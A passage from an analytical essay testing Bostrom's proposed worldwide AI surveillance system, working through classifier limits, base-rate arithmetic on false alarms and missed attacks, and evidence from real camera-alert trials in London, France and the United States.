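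They found a similar effect with artificial videos. They took still images from crime videos in the UCF-Crime training set and used a video generator to make clips of people behaving normally in the same settings. PEL flagged 56 per cent of the frames in these clips, compared with 0.5 per cent of normal frames in the ordinary test. Another model, whose developers had marked the exact frames of each crime in its training videos, flagged 14 per cent of the artificial footage at the same threshold and almost none at a stricter one. The risk for the Panopticon is that a model trained on a few attacks prepared in laboratories will flag every laboratory.

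### How recognisable are the preparations?

Bostrom asked how long it takes to prepare a weapon, whether the preparations are visible on camera, and whether they differ from behaviour that nobody wants to ban. His "easy nukes" show that good answers to two of these questions are not enough. The glass, metal and battery are visible on camera. Few people would need to arrange them in that way, so a state could ban it with little disruption, and a vision-language model given a written description could probably recognise it. But somebody with the parts at hand might finish in a few minutes. If the software waits for a one-minute window to end and the officer then takes three minutes to review it, four minutes have passed before anyone acts.

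If a pathogen takes a year to make, the authorities have far more time to detect the project. The software would analyse over half a million one-minute windows of each person involved, and only one of them has to trigger a flag. But if none of those windows looks different from legitimate work, the software will either miss the project, however long it lasts, or flag everyone in the same profession.

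Legitimate and malicious laboratory work can look the same on camera because both may involve the same equipment, protective clothing and hand movements. A camera can show someone transferring a liquid between containers, but usually not what the liquid contains or what the person intends to do with it.

The same difficulty already arises with shoplifting. Liu and colleagues had people re-examine UCF-Crime, and the reviewers classified at least 30 per cent of the videos labelled as stealing, shoplifting or burglary as normal. A person taking a T-shirt from a shelf may be a thief or a member of staff. The video often does not show which, so better image recognition cannot solve this problem.

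Governments can partly change the answer to Bostrom's third question by requiring a licence for certain kinds of biological work. The software could then check whether a person had permission to do that work in that place, which is much easier than judging intentions from hand movements. This would help against people working in secret at home, but not against a licensed scientist who does approved work for a malicious purpose.

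The standard tests also label only the crime itself, while Bostrom's system would need to react earlier, during the preparations. *Structured Evidence Selection* lists among its model's failures cases in which the relevant behaviour came before the labelled event. Liu and colleagues propose a measure that rewards early detection, but it too starts counting when the incident begins.

### Learning without examples

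Benschop and colleagues note that training data often has few or no examples of rare and criminal events. No examples exist of a weapon that nobody has invented yet. The lack of examples affects each of the three methods differently.

A classifier trained on named actions would need staged or simulated footage. *GTA-Crime* (2025), for example, is a set of clips of shootings and stabbings made inside a video game, with views resembling those of security cameras. Its developers could make these clips because people know what a stabbing looks like, but a simulation of an unknown attack would contain only what its designers had thought of.

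Anomaly detectors don't need examples, but they find unusual behaviour, which Rashidi points out is not necessarily a threat. Most of it is harmless, and a careful attacker who works in a laboratory every day may do nothing statistically unusual.

Vision-language models need a description of what to look for. Once a new weapon is known, experts could quickly describe the preparations for it, and the software might recognise them even if its training data included no examples. But a description precise enough to distinguish these preparations from ordinary work could also teach someone how to carry them out. If the software ran on the tags, as in the cheaper designs, the operators would have to send that description to billions of devices. A vaguer description would be safer to distribute but would probably produce more false alarms and more misses.

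The lack of examples makes the software hard to test as well as to train. Operators could measure the false positive rate accurately because almost all footage is harmless, but they could not measure sensitivity the same way. A detector might catch every staged attack and still miss the first real one if the attacker used a method nobody had staged.

### Following a person for days

The best reason to expect classifiers to improve is that almost all these tests gave them only a few seconds or minutes of footage at a time. Someone who had followed the person in the T-shirt video for a week would know whether that person worked in the shop. Software with a similar memory could connect a purchase on Monday with a search on Wednesday and an odd piece of equipment on Saturday, none of which means much alone. Bostrom's tags also record conversations and screens, so the software might infer more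 about someone's intentions from what they say and read than from what they do with their hands.

There is little direct evidence for this. Yao and colleagues lengthened their clips from one second to three. On ShanghaiTech this improved the results for most prompts, raising the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, by up to 0.17. On CHAD it made little difference to the results and sometimes made them worse. *Beyond Hazard Resemblance* (2026) describes a system that compares each two-second interval with the ones just before and after it, so it also uses only a few seconds of context. Borodin and colleagues list handling long-term context among the field's unsolved problems. Results from three-second clips predict little about how well a system would interpret three days of someone's life.

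One plausible way to build such a system cheaply is for the software to write a short caption for each minute, much as *MoG-VLM* does for shorter windows, and for a language model to read the accumulated log. Fifty tokens a minute would come to about 500,000 tokens a week. Rereading the past week once a day at the Flash-Lite price would cost about US$55 per person per year, in addition to the cost of analysing the video and writing the captions. However, the captions would have to include the right details before anyone knew which details mattered, and a whole year of work might be described only as "pours liquid into a flask".

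A government could test the idea on a small scale before building the system. Volunteers could wear tags for several months, while some of them secretly collected harmless objects, such as Bostrom's glass, metal and battery, and assembled them as a stand-in for a weapon. The organisers would then learn how many of these people the software flagged, and how many of the other volunteers it flagged by mistake. The trial would only measure sensitivity to a plan the organisers had invented, but it would provide better evidence than a test on three-second clips.

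## False alarms and missed attacks when attackers are rare

A trial with volunteers would measure the classifier's sensitivity and false positive rate. An officer reviewing a flagged clip needs to know the classifier's precision, which also depends on how rare attackers are.

### From accuracy to precision

Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate. Out of N windows, b × N are real, and the software flags s × b × N of them. The other (1 − b) × N are harmless, and it flags f × (1 − b) × N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

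precision = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

This is a form of Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of a flag given an attack into the probability of an attack given a flag. People tend to estimate the second probability from the test's accuracy alone and forget how rare attacks are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates the fallacy with a medical test that is 99 per cent accurate for both sick and healthy people. Suppose one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, the test identifies 99 of the 100 who are sick, but 9,999 healthy people also test positive. Someone with a positive result therefore has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill.

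Axelsson wrote about software that raises an alarm when someone breaks into a computer system. He imagined a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. With perfect sensitivity and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66 per cent of the alarms would be real. If sensitivity fell to 70 per cent, 58 per cent would still be real. If sensitivity stayed perfect but the false positive rate rose to 1 in 1,000, only 2 per cent would be. He concluded that false alarms limit such a system's usefulness more than its ability to recognise attacks does.

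In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson compared his target with published tests. Several detectors had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, though a few came close to the target. In the largest test, sensitivity fell sharply for attacks new to the software. He also cited research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, and inferred that most people would have lost all faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings were false.

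### One false alarm per million windows

Bostrom's guess of one person in a million gives about 8,200 potential attackers. If each makes one attempt a year, visible in exactly one window, there are about 22 real cases a day among 11.8 trillion windows. The base rate is about 2 in a trillion, ten million times lower than in Axelsson's example.

If the software had perfect sensitivity and a false positive rate of one in a million, it would flag the 22 real cases and 11.8 million harmless windows every day, so about two alarms in a million would be real. To match Axelsson's 66 per cent, the false positive rate would have to be about one in a trillion, which would mean about a dozen false alarms a day worldwide.

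At three minutes per alarm, a reviewer can check 160 in an eight-hour shift. The system would need about 74,000 reviewers on duty each day, or roughly 120,000 employees allowing for weekends and holidays. This is affordable, since at US$50,000 a year per employee it would cost about 75 cents per person watched, a small part of the US$140 Bostrom estimates. But a reviewer working 220 shifts a year would see a real case only about once every 15 years.

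A false positive rate of one in 10,000 would multiply the false alarms, reviewers and cost by a hundred. The system would need 7.4 million reviewers on duty, at a cost of about US$75 per person watched. The average person would trigger a false alarm every week, compared with every two years at the lower rate.

Even one in 10,000 is far better than the benchmark results suggest. With a classifier AUC of 0.99, reviewing each person's 32 daily false alarms would take 96 minutes, so one person in five would have to review footage for a full shift every day.

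Critics have used the same reasoning against real surveillance programmes. In *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy*, the security specialist Schneier (2006) endorsed a calculation by Floyd Rudmin, a professor at a Norwegian university. Rudmin found that the US National Security Agency could not detect terrorists through such programmes unless terrorists were far more common and its methods far more accurate. In *We're Giving Up Privacy and Getting Little in Return*, Schneier wrote that even with a system he called unrealistically accurate, the police would have to investigate 27 million potential plots a day to find one real plot a month.

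Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, had already objected that most technical critiques of this kind made simplistic assumptions about the data, the classifiers and the design of the whole system. They simulated a more realistic system, and Jensen reports that its accuracy could be substantially improved. Taipale (2007) told a US Senate committee that many critics who cited false positives based their criticism on a fundamental misunderstanding. The worked example above is simplistic, especially because it gives the software only one chance to detect each attacker.

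### How many attacks can get through

If 8,200 people each attempt one attack a year and the system stops a share *q* of the attempts, the expected number of successful attacks a year is 8,200 × (1 − *q*). To keep this below one, *q* must exceed 1 − 1/8,200, or about 99.988 per cent.

Whether that is strict enough depends on the weapon. A system that stopped 99 per cent of city-destroying attacks would let 82 through in a year. At a million deaths each, they would kill 1 per cent of the world's population, well short of the 15 per cent in Bostrom's definition of devastation. With a pathogen that kills billions, a single successful attack would meet that definition, so stopping 99.988 per cent is not enough. At that rate, about one attack a year would be expected to succeed, and if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year is 63 per cent. Reducing that chance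 to 1 per cent would require a system that missed only about one attempt in 800,000.

These figures apply to the whole chain, in which the tag must record the preparations, the software must flag them, the officer must recognise them and the police must arrive in time. The overall catch rate is the product of the four success rates, each measured among the attacks for which the previous step succeeded. If each is 99 per cent, the overall rate is about 96 per cent, and about 320 attacks succeed. To reach 99.988 per cent overall, each would have to be about 99.997 per cent. The 3 per cent of people who live beyond any 3G signal would alone prevent that.

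When each stage is tested separately on all the attacks, multiplying their success rates can underestimate the share of attacks the whole system catches. If the software and the officers each miss 1 per cent of attacks, multiplying gives about 98 per cent, but the system catches 99 per cent if both miss the same attacks.

Human review also removes a proportion of the false alarms, which is the reason for having it. If officers correctly dismissed 99 per cent of 11.8 million false alarms a day, 118,000 would remain.

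### Moving the threshold

The table shows how much the choice of threshold matters by comparing three thresholds for a hypothetical classifier with an AUC of about 0.99999, far better than any in the benchmark tests. It uses the same bell-curve model as before and assumes each attack is visible in one window.

| False positive rate | Sensitivity | Attacks missed per year | False alarms per day | Reviewers on duty |
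|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 89% | 870 | 11.8 million | 74,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98.9% | 92 | 1.18 billion | 7.4 million |
| 1 in 100 | 99.988% | 1 | 118 billion | 740 million |

With the highest threshold, the review stations are manageable but hundreds of attacks go undetected. Lowering the threshold as far as possible reduces the software's misses to about one attack a year, but 9 per cent of the world's population must then be on duty at the stations. Even with this imaginary classifier, no threshold keeps both the staffing and the number of missed attacks acceptably low.

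Officials would also have reasons to set the threshold so low that it produced more flags than staff could review. The ACLU, the American civil liberties organisation, points out that when someone dismissed as one of many false positives turns out to be a real threat, everyone will see that the government had flagged that person. The dismissal then looks like negligence, even if the flag was no different from millions of others. An officer who expects that criticism will tend to send doubtful cases on to the police.

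### Long preparations

The table assumes that each attack is visible for only one minute, which may make the design look much worse than it is. If each dangerous window has a probability *p* of triggering a flag, and the windows are independent, the chance of missing all *n* of them is (1 − p) to the power *n*. With p at 1 per cent, 897 windows, or about 15 hours of visible preparation, are enough for a 99.988 per cent chance of at least one flag.

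The operators could therefore set a very high threshold. If the classifier with an AUC of 0.99, which needed one person in five as a reviewer, has to catch only 1 per cent of dangerous windows, its false positive rate falls to about one in 100 million under the bell-curve model. That would produce 115,000 false alarms a day, which about 720 reviewers could handle. On these assumptions, the design works if attackers prepare for a long time, even with a classifier not much better than today's best.

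It is much less effective against a weapon that is quick to make. Someone who finished making one in four hours would have about a 9 per cent chance of escaping the same system, so more than 700 attacks a year would succeed. Some flags would also come too late to act on.

Another way to use repeated chances is to wait for several flags before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond. Like Axelsson, it starts from the problem that acting on every signal is too costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

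Suppose the operators keep the false positive rate of one in a million but report a person only after several flags within a year. If false flags fall at random, they would still report about 130 million innocent people a year with a threshold of three flags, but only about two people with a threshold of ten. An attacker who spent two hours a day on visible preparations, with only a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flag in each window, would collect about 44 flags a year and reach the tenth after about twelve weeks.

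The rule of three shows how accumulated evidence can mislead in a large population. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) makes this objection to systems that flag people for matching enough items on a list, because in a large enough population "accumulated coincidences quickly overwhelm the signal". A stricter rule, such as the rule of ten here, can filter out random coincidences, but most coincidences in people's lives are not random.

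### Flags that cluster

Footage of the same person in two consecutive minutes is usually very similar, and so is footage of the same laboratory on two Tuesdays. If the software misjudges one, it will probably misjudge the other. Axelsson noted that it is unclear how much data a detector should examine before one can say it has missed an attack, a related difficulty he called the unit of analysis problem.

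Dependence between windows can remove most of the reduction in missed attacks that long preparation would otherwise bring. Suppose 1 per cent of attackers prepare in a way the software never detects. The system would then miss 82 attacks a year, whether the attackers took 15 hours or 15 months to prepare. The formula for independent windows would give a catch rate close to 100 per cent.

Dependence has mixed effects on false alarms. Suppose all 11.8 million false alarms a day came from 10 million people whose ordinary work resembles weapon-making. Each would trigger more than one a day, and the ten-flag rule would report them all within about nine days. Roughly 1,200 innocent people would be reported for every attacker, compared with almost none if the false alarms were spread at random.

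But 10 million people are far fewer than 8.2 billion, and officers don't have to investigate the same person anew every day. If an investigator spent a full eight-hour shift on each of them once a year, about 27,000 investigators would have to be on duty each day, compared with 74,000 reviewers spending three minutes per case in the original example. However, investigators would then largely ignore new flags on people they had already cleared. A scientist who passed an investigation in February and became dangerous in March would have almost a year to work before the next one.

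So clustered false alarms need not ruin the design if the operators count people instead of windows. Clustered misses are harder to handle, because more staff would not help and the operators might not know about them until an attack succeeded.

### Fewer attempts

The assumption of one attempt per person per year is probably pessimistic. People imprisoned for an attempt cannot try again the next year, so after the first year most attempts would come from people who had only recently decided to attack. Punishment does not deter the apocalyptic residual, but near-certain failure might discourage some of them, because a person willing to die to destroy a city may see no point in dying in a failed attempt.

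If 99 per cent of attackers gave up, there would be 82 attempts a year instead of 8,200, and the system would have to stop only 98.8 per cent of them to keep the expected number of successes below one. But the number of false alarms would stay the same, because they come from everyone else. At a false positive rate of one in a million, the system would still need 74,000 reviewers, and only about two alarms in 100 million would be real. Officers would see attackers less often as deterrence improved, and the remaining attackers might be the most careful ones.

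If Bostrom's guess is wrong and only one person in 100 million belongs to the residual, the same calculation lowers the required catch rate to 98.8 per cent, but the staffing bill does not change.

### What a frightened public might accept

A frightened public might tolerate low precision, such as Bostrom's hundred innocent prisoners for every plotter. He also mentions the possibility of locking people up whenever unreliable indicators suggest a greater than 1 per cent chance that they will attempt a city-destroying act. Public opinion may well move in this direction. According to the National Academies' *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), support for counterterrorism measures appears to depend strongly on how people perceive the threat.

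Acting on Bostrom's 1 per cent probability would mean about a hundred false alarms for each real attack, far more than a court would normally tolerate. Software deciding alone would still fall far short of that standard. If it wrongly flags one window of footage in a million, and each attack is visible in only one window, the probability that a flag is correct is about 2 in a million, about 5,000 times lower than Bostrom's figure. About 40 per cent of the world's population would trigger at least one false alarm within a year.

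The ratio could apply instead to the people whom officers decide to detain. With 22 real cases a day, the officers could wrongly detain about 2,200 people a day, or 820,000 a year. They would have to dismiss 99.98 per cent of the 11.8 million daily false alarms, spending three minutes on each, while dismissing almost none of the real ones.

If attackers needed 15 hours of visible preparation and the windows were independent, the officers would receive only 115,000 false alarms a day and would have to dismiss 98 per cent of them. A real attacker would trigger about nine flags on average, so the officers could mistakenly dismiss one and still catch the attacker. Their job would be much easier, mostly because of the length of the preparation, though the public's tolerance would also make a small difference.

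Bostrom suggests a milder policy for people under weak suspicion: barring them from the equipment and materials they would need for an attack. An innocent person would lose much less from this than from a prison sentence, so the public might accept many more than a hundred mistakes per plotter. Officers could then act on doubtful cases without detaining anyone. But this restriction would not help against easy nukes, because their ingredients are everywhere.

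## What existing flag-and-review systems have recorded

Software already monitors camera footage in stations, streets, schools and shops and alerts a person when it flags something. None of these systems is used to detect preparations for mass destruction, but their records show how flagging and review work in practice.

Transport for London (TfL) ran a year-long trial at Willesden Green Underground station from October 2022. Software analysed pictures from the station's old analogue cameras, apparently 24 of them, and sent alerts to supervisors on a computer or an iPad. *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review* is TfL's own account of this "proof of concept", so it is not independent.

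France ran a similar but larger trial around the 2024 Olympics. A law of May 2023 allowed software to detect eight kinds of event, including intrusions, abandoned objects and firearms, but not to identify anyone. The Paris police, the railway company SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes used the software at about 30 events, with roughly 800 cameras at 70 sites. The law also created an independent committee, the Comité d'évaluation, which assessed the results in *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). The committee visited sites, but most of its statistics came from the operators.

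SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them, which makes such software attractive.

### Correct alarms that nobody needed

The Comité d'évaluation separates two kinds of false alarm. In a technical false alarm, the software is wrong about what the camera shows, for example when it mistakes a puddle for a suitcase. In an operational false alarm, it correctly detects something nobody needs to know about, such as a maintenance worker on the tracks. The table counts useful alarms separately from correct ones.

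| Operator and period | Alarms | Technically correct | Useful to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | 2,085 | 1,569 (75%) | 14 (0.7%) |
| SNCF, Olympics, abandoned objects only | 270 | 102 (38%) | 21 (8%) |
| Paris police, Paralympics | 431 | 386 (90%) | 55 (13%) |

Each operator defined its own categories, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but the gap between the last two columns is large in every row. Of the 102 objects that SNCF's software correctly reported as unattended, 81 were cleaning or maintenance equipment.

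RATP attributed its low figure to the exceptional number of police and other staff already in its stations, who would have noticed most problems anyway. That is plausible, so the software might be more useful on an ordinary day. The committee saw a clearer benefit at Vaires-sur-Marne, an Olympic site where the cameras covered a large uninhabited area without permanent patrols.

Willesden Green had the same difficulty without the Olympic crowds. The software generated over 7,000 alerts for unauthorised access. Many came from a platform gate that train drivers passed through whenever a train terminated there, and TfL eventually stopped monitoring that gate. TfL judged the litter detector very accurate, but it reported so many newspapers and paper cups that staff became frustrated, and TfL switched it off.

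The precision figures in the previous section counted every flag on a harmless person as a false alarm. The French and London records suggest that many such flags would accurately describe what the person was doing. Software might correctly report that a microbiologist is growing bacteria. A better camera or classifier would not prevent that flag, and the officer would still have to spend three minutes on it.

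### Events the software could and could not recognise

The French software did best with events that depend on where people are or which way they are moving. Staff marked a zone, such as a railway track, on each camera's picture, and the software reported anyone who entered it. Across six events, about three-quarters of SNCF's 893 intrusion alarms were technically correct, compared with one-third of the 629 alarms for abandoned objects. For those, the software had to decide whether an object belonged to somebody, and it sometimes mistook people sitting still, including homeless people, for luggage.

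The software did worst at detecting fires and people who had fallen. The fire detectors reacted to headlights, illuminated signs and fountains at sunrise or sunset. In Cannes, the software flagged a kerb as a person on the ground.

Firearms matter more for the Panopticon, and only Cannes tested for them. At the film festival in May 2024, people set off alarms by stretching out an arm or scratching their nose, while the software missed some guns that police officers carried close to their bodies. After the city lowered the cameras and adjusted the settings, the software recognised the rifles of soldiers on patrol at the Christmas market, but it still confused guns with bag straps and pushchairs. Officers went to check something in person after only one alarm in Cannes, which was set off by a blunt katana won at a funfair stall.

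Transport for London (TfL) wanted to detect aggression but gave up, partly because it lacked training data. It detected raised arms instead, which produced 66 alerts, some of them triggered by staff simulating the behaviour. The Panopticon's operators might also have too few examples of a rare kind of attack to train a detector, and might have to look for a gesture that sometimes accompanies it.

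TfL's attempt to prevent suicides came closest to detecting an intention. With advice from safeguarding specialists, TfL chose signs based partly on earlier suicide attempts, such as standing over the yellow line for more than 30 seconds or sitting on a bench for more than ten minutes. The system issued over 4,500 of these alerts. Staff made many more announcements asking people to step back, which may have been worthwhile even if almost nobody was in danger. TfL does not say how many of these passengers were contemplating suicide, so it is unclear whether the signs identified the right people.

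All these systems depended on fixed cameras. When a knock or maintenance moved a camera, the hand-drawn zones no longer matched the picture, and the software produced many false alarms and misses. Bostrom's tags could not use such zones because a camera worn around the neck moves all day, so the detectors that worked best in France, which relied on zones, are the hardest to copy. Better models might not need zones. The Comité d'évaluation expected newer products that combine vision and language models to perform very well, though it thought they would be complicated to regulate, and the French operators did not test any.

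### Whether anyone responded

At the Cannes festival, the system raised 37,194 alarms. Staff examined 25,639 of them, none of which required sending an officer, and left nearly a third unexamined. The festival lasted 12 days and never used more than 17 cameras at once, so each camera produced an alarm at least every eight minutes on average.

Cannes raised the threshold for later events. Managers and staff described the reduction in alarms as decisive, and they may well be right that a tool is better when people can keep up with it. But with a higher threshold, the system also misses more real incidents, and the city did not measure how many.

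Supervisors at Willesden Green received a much more manageable number of alerts, about 55 a day. The system generated over 44,000 in total, more than half of them for fare evasion. TfL had the software acknowledge about 25,000 automatically and sent the other 19,000 or so to supervisors, who could mark each one as invalid, valid with action required, or valid with no action required. They acknowledged just over 60 per cent. That percentage includes alerts they marked as invalid, so it doesn't measure how often the software was right.

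For the alerts intended to prevent suicides, the proportion was 36 per cent. Supervisors had other work, and an agreement with the trade unions had made using the system voluntary. Some answered hours or days late, until TfL set the software to close any alert that nobody had answered within an hour. Responses also declined towards the end of the trial. TfL concluded that future versions should be an essential part of supervisors' equipment. Bostrom's officers would have no other job, which should help, but supervisors at Willesden Green ignored alarms even though there were only two or three an hour.

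Responding promptly to an alert is useless if nobody can reach the scene in time, and SNCF did not use the software in stations where staff could not have got there quickly. RATP said that it halved the time between an alert and its staff's intervention. But there were few interventions. The Paris police made one, and SNCF made four during the Olympic and Paralympic Games and three in earlier tests. RATP passed 62 cases to its security control room, a few of which led staff to intervene. The Comité d'évaluation called the number of interventions extremely low for the resources involved, which included about €886,000 for the contract, and judged the overall benefit "limited but real".

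### A cancelled alarm in Baltimore County

In October 2025, a gun-detection system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a 16-year-old student holding a bag of crisps. Omnilert, which supplied the system, said its reviewers looked at the image, thought it showed a gun and passed it to the school district. The district's security staff saw there was no gun and cancelled the alert. But the principal did not know about the cancellation and reported the alarm to the school's police officer, who called for support. Armed police arrived, handcuffed the student and searched him.

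Omnilert said the system had worked as designed. This is true in a narrow sense, since the software flagged something that looked like a gun and people then checked it. One of the two checks was correct. The failure came afterwards because the people who could send the police had received the alarm but not the correction.

Any system in which several people can act on a flag could fail in the same way. If Bostrom's officer sends a police unit and then realises that the flag was a mistake, the correction has to reach the unit before it acts. Sending the first alarm to more people would speed up the response but make it harder to call off. An operator could avoid this by waiting until review is complete before alerting the police, but the delay might matter with a weapon that takes only minutes to prepare.

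### Events the software missed

The surest way to count events the software missed is for people to watch all the footage and compare their findings with the alarms, but the French operators rarely had the staff for this. The Comité d'évaluation repeatedly asked for checks on a sample of footage, and some operators did a few. It also wanted staff to test the software by deliberately leaving bags behind or entering forbidden zones.

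There is little evidence on how many events the software missed. At Vaires-sur-Marne, it detected two police patrols in a forbidden zone. At the committee's request, the police checked for others and found none, so the software had caught both. SNCF searched its incident reports for missed events and found none that matched what the software was set to detect on the cameras in use. This is mildly reassuring, but the search could not find incidents that nobody reported.

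The operators also chose settings that avoided false alarms. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd movements so high that the software raised no alarm of this type during the Olympics. Several operators defined a dangerous crowd as more than ten people with over five per square metre. SNCF then reported 100 per cent precision for crowd density, based on five alarms. That figure does not account for dangerous crowds the software missed.

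TfL's team staged examples of each kind of event and reviewed recordings to check whether the software had missed any. For fare evasion, the team watched several hours of recordings, noted fare dodgers the software had missed and used those cases to improve it. The number of fare evasion alerts then rose enormously. Before that, a reader could have taken a low number of alerts as a sign that most passengers were paying.

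Some failures disrupted detection of every kind of event at once. The Willesden Green system was offline for several days because the SIM card in its router had used up its data allowance. Another time, a processor failed, and the team realised only when tests that should have triggered alerts produced none. These failures happened at one station with a dedicated technical team. A worldwide system would need a way to tell a day without threats from a day when the software was not working.

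### Expansion without proof of success

France kept and extended its system although the evidence was inconclusive. In a 2025 review, the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, found the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. All four operators had praised the technology, which the senators counted as a reason to continue the experiment. In *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO*, Dumortier (2026) points out that neither members of parliament nor the evaluation committee thought the technology had contributed significantly to the security of the Games.

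The experiment was due to end in March 2025. Parliament first extended it to the end of 2027, then to the end of 2030 through an August 2026 law known as RIPOST. During the debate, the senator Marie-Pierre de la Gontrie said that the software did not work for crowd movements or weapons and gave uneven results for abandoned objects. The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, called the software an indispensable aid for people watching many screens, according to Public Sénat, the parliamentary television channel.

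The new law also lets the software monitor buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, not just sports and cultural events. Başhoruz (2026), in *France : le Conseil constitutionnel valide l'essentiel du projet de loi RIPOST*, reports that the transport minister named airports, the Gare du Nord in Paris and Marseille's main station as candidates. Each authorisation lasts at most three months, but the authorities can renew it. La Quadrature du Net, which campaigns against the technology, argues in *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) that this allows almost permanent use. In early October the interior ministry had still not published the list of sites, according to Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale… comment la police surveille vraiment les manifestations* (2026).

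TfL has also continued to test AI. ActonW3's *TfL Plans Use of AI to Identify Risks on Platforms* describes a trial at Custom House station, in east London, of software meant to detect people and objects on the tracks. This task is much narrower than the 11 categories at Willesden Green, and probably more promising.

Shops have adopted similar software without any comparable evaluation. Paul Midy, a member of the French parliament who wants to legalise it, says that 2,000 to 3,000 French shops already use programs that flag gestures such as slipping a product into a bag. Boursorama's *L'Assemblée approuve les caméras algorithmiques dans les commerces contre le vol* quotes a Paris pharmacist who pays €200 a month and says she prevents €4,000 of theft a year. By her figures, she saves €1,600 a year after paying for the software, and she also avoids paying a guard. But this is one user's estimate,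 and it leaves out how many innocent shoppers the software flagged. Parliament left Midy's proposal out of RIPOST.

An operator can value such a system even if it catches few people, because it makes a few guards' work easier. So continued use is weak evidence that the alarms are accurate, and even weaker evidence that the software would catch nearly every attacker.

### Matching faces to a list

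Live facial recognition has a much better record. London's Metropolitan Police puts cameras in a street, compares passing faces with a list of wanted people and lets officers decide whether to stop anyone the software matches. For the year to September 2025, the force reported about 2,000 alerts, ten of them false, from more than three million faces. By the force's own figures, then, over 99 per cent of alerts were correct, and there was one false alert for roughly every 300,000 faces.

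At that rate, checking everyone in the world once a day would produce about 27,000 false alerts daily, which about 170 reviewers could handle. A much longer list would produce more false alerts, because each face would have more chances to resemble one on it. Even so, the staffing problem that makes the Panopticon unworkable in most of the earlier examples would be fairly small.

Matching a face is easier than detecting an intention because the police have a photograph of each wanted person, and the software only has to measure how closely two faces resemble each other. An officer can check a match by comparing the same two pictures and then asking the person for identification. The police can also measure how often the software misses a face by adding volunteers' photographs to the watchlist and having the volunteers walk past the camera. None of this works for someone whose plan is secret,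 because the police have no reference image of an intention to compare with the footage.

Face matching would therefore suit Bostrom's smaller system, which tags only people on a list. It could find someone on the list who had taken off their tag, but it would not help find attackers who weren't on the list.

### Listening for gunshots

ShotSpotter, a system used by many American police forces, locates gunfire with microphones on buildings and lamp posts. Software picks out sounds that may be shots, and the company's reviewers examine them before the company alerts the police. Chicago's inspector general found in 2021 that police recorded evidence of a gun crime after only about one in ten of these alerts. New York City's comptroller found in a 2024 audit that police had confirmed about one in eight of the June 2023 alerts as shootings. Chicago stopped using the system in 2024.

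An unconfirmed alert may still be correct, since someone can fire a gun, hit nothing and leave before the police arrive. The company has fairly made this point in its defence, but it also means that neither the company nor its critics can work out the alerts' true precision from police records.

These alerts had already passed human review. A reviewer can replay a bang and look at its waveform, but cannot go to the street to find out what made it. A reviewer in Bostrom's system would have more information, including several camera angles and the wearer's answers to questions. But if the flag concerns a flask of clear liquid, the reviewer may be no better than the software at telling what it contains.

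### Applying the records to a worldwide system

RATP's figures allow a rough comparison with the Panopticon. If all 300 of its cameras ran throughout the 17 days of the Olympics, the software examined about 7.3 million minutes of footage and raised one alarm for every 3,500 minutes. At that rate, tags on 8.2 billion people would produce about 3.4 billion alarms a day, which would require 21 million reviewers on duty. If the cameras ran for only part of each day, the real rate was higher. But a tag might produce fewer alarms than a station camera, because it mostly records one person's surroundings while the camera films crowds.

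RATP achieved its rate with staff who adjusted each camera for local conditions, and it was looking for things that happen in stations every day. About three in four alarms were technically correct, largely because so many people enter forbidden areas. If there had been almost no intruders, most of the same software's alarms would have been mistakes, by Bayes' rule. The percentages in the table therefore wouldn't apply to attackers who are millions of times rarer.

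The practical difficulties seem more likely to recur in a worldwide system. Weather changed the pictures, mobile connections were sometimes too slow to send enough frames, and temporary furniture at the Gare du Nord set off alarms. Each time, someone who knew the place could find the cause and adjust the settings. The operators of 8.2 billion moving cameras would have to automate most of that work.

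The operators of a worldwide system would also find it harder to learn from their mistakes. TfL's team could recognise a person jumping over a ticket gate when they rewatched their recordings. Someone rewatching a year of laboratory work might not recognise the preparation of a weapon, and would then wrongly record that the software had missed nothing.

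## How well one person judges flagged footage

The officer who receives a flagged clip has about three minutes to work out what is happening in an unfamiliar place, guess what the person intends and decide whether to act. The closest evidence on how well people would do this comes from studies of airport screeners, radiologists and volunteers searching pictures for rare objects, and of doctors receiving advice from AI. The officer's task is harder than most of theirs because intentions, unlike guns or tumours, can't be seen in a picture.

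### Missing what is rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30 per cent when only one display in a hundred did. They also decided more quickly that there was nothing to find when tools were rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

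*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were about as good at telling them from other objects as when targets were more common, but they needed much more evidence before saying yes. In effect, they raised their own threshold, as an operator might raise the classifier's. The average shift was very large, at 1.8 standard deviations, although small studies reported the biggest shifts and may have inflated the average.

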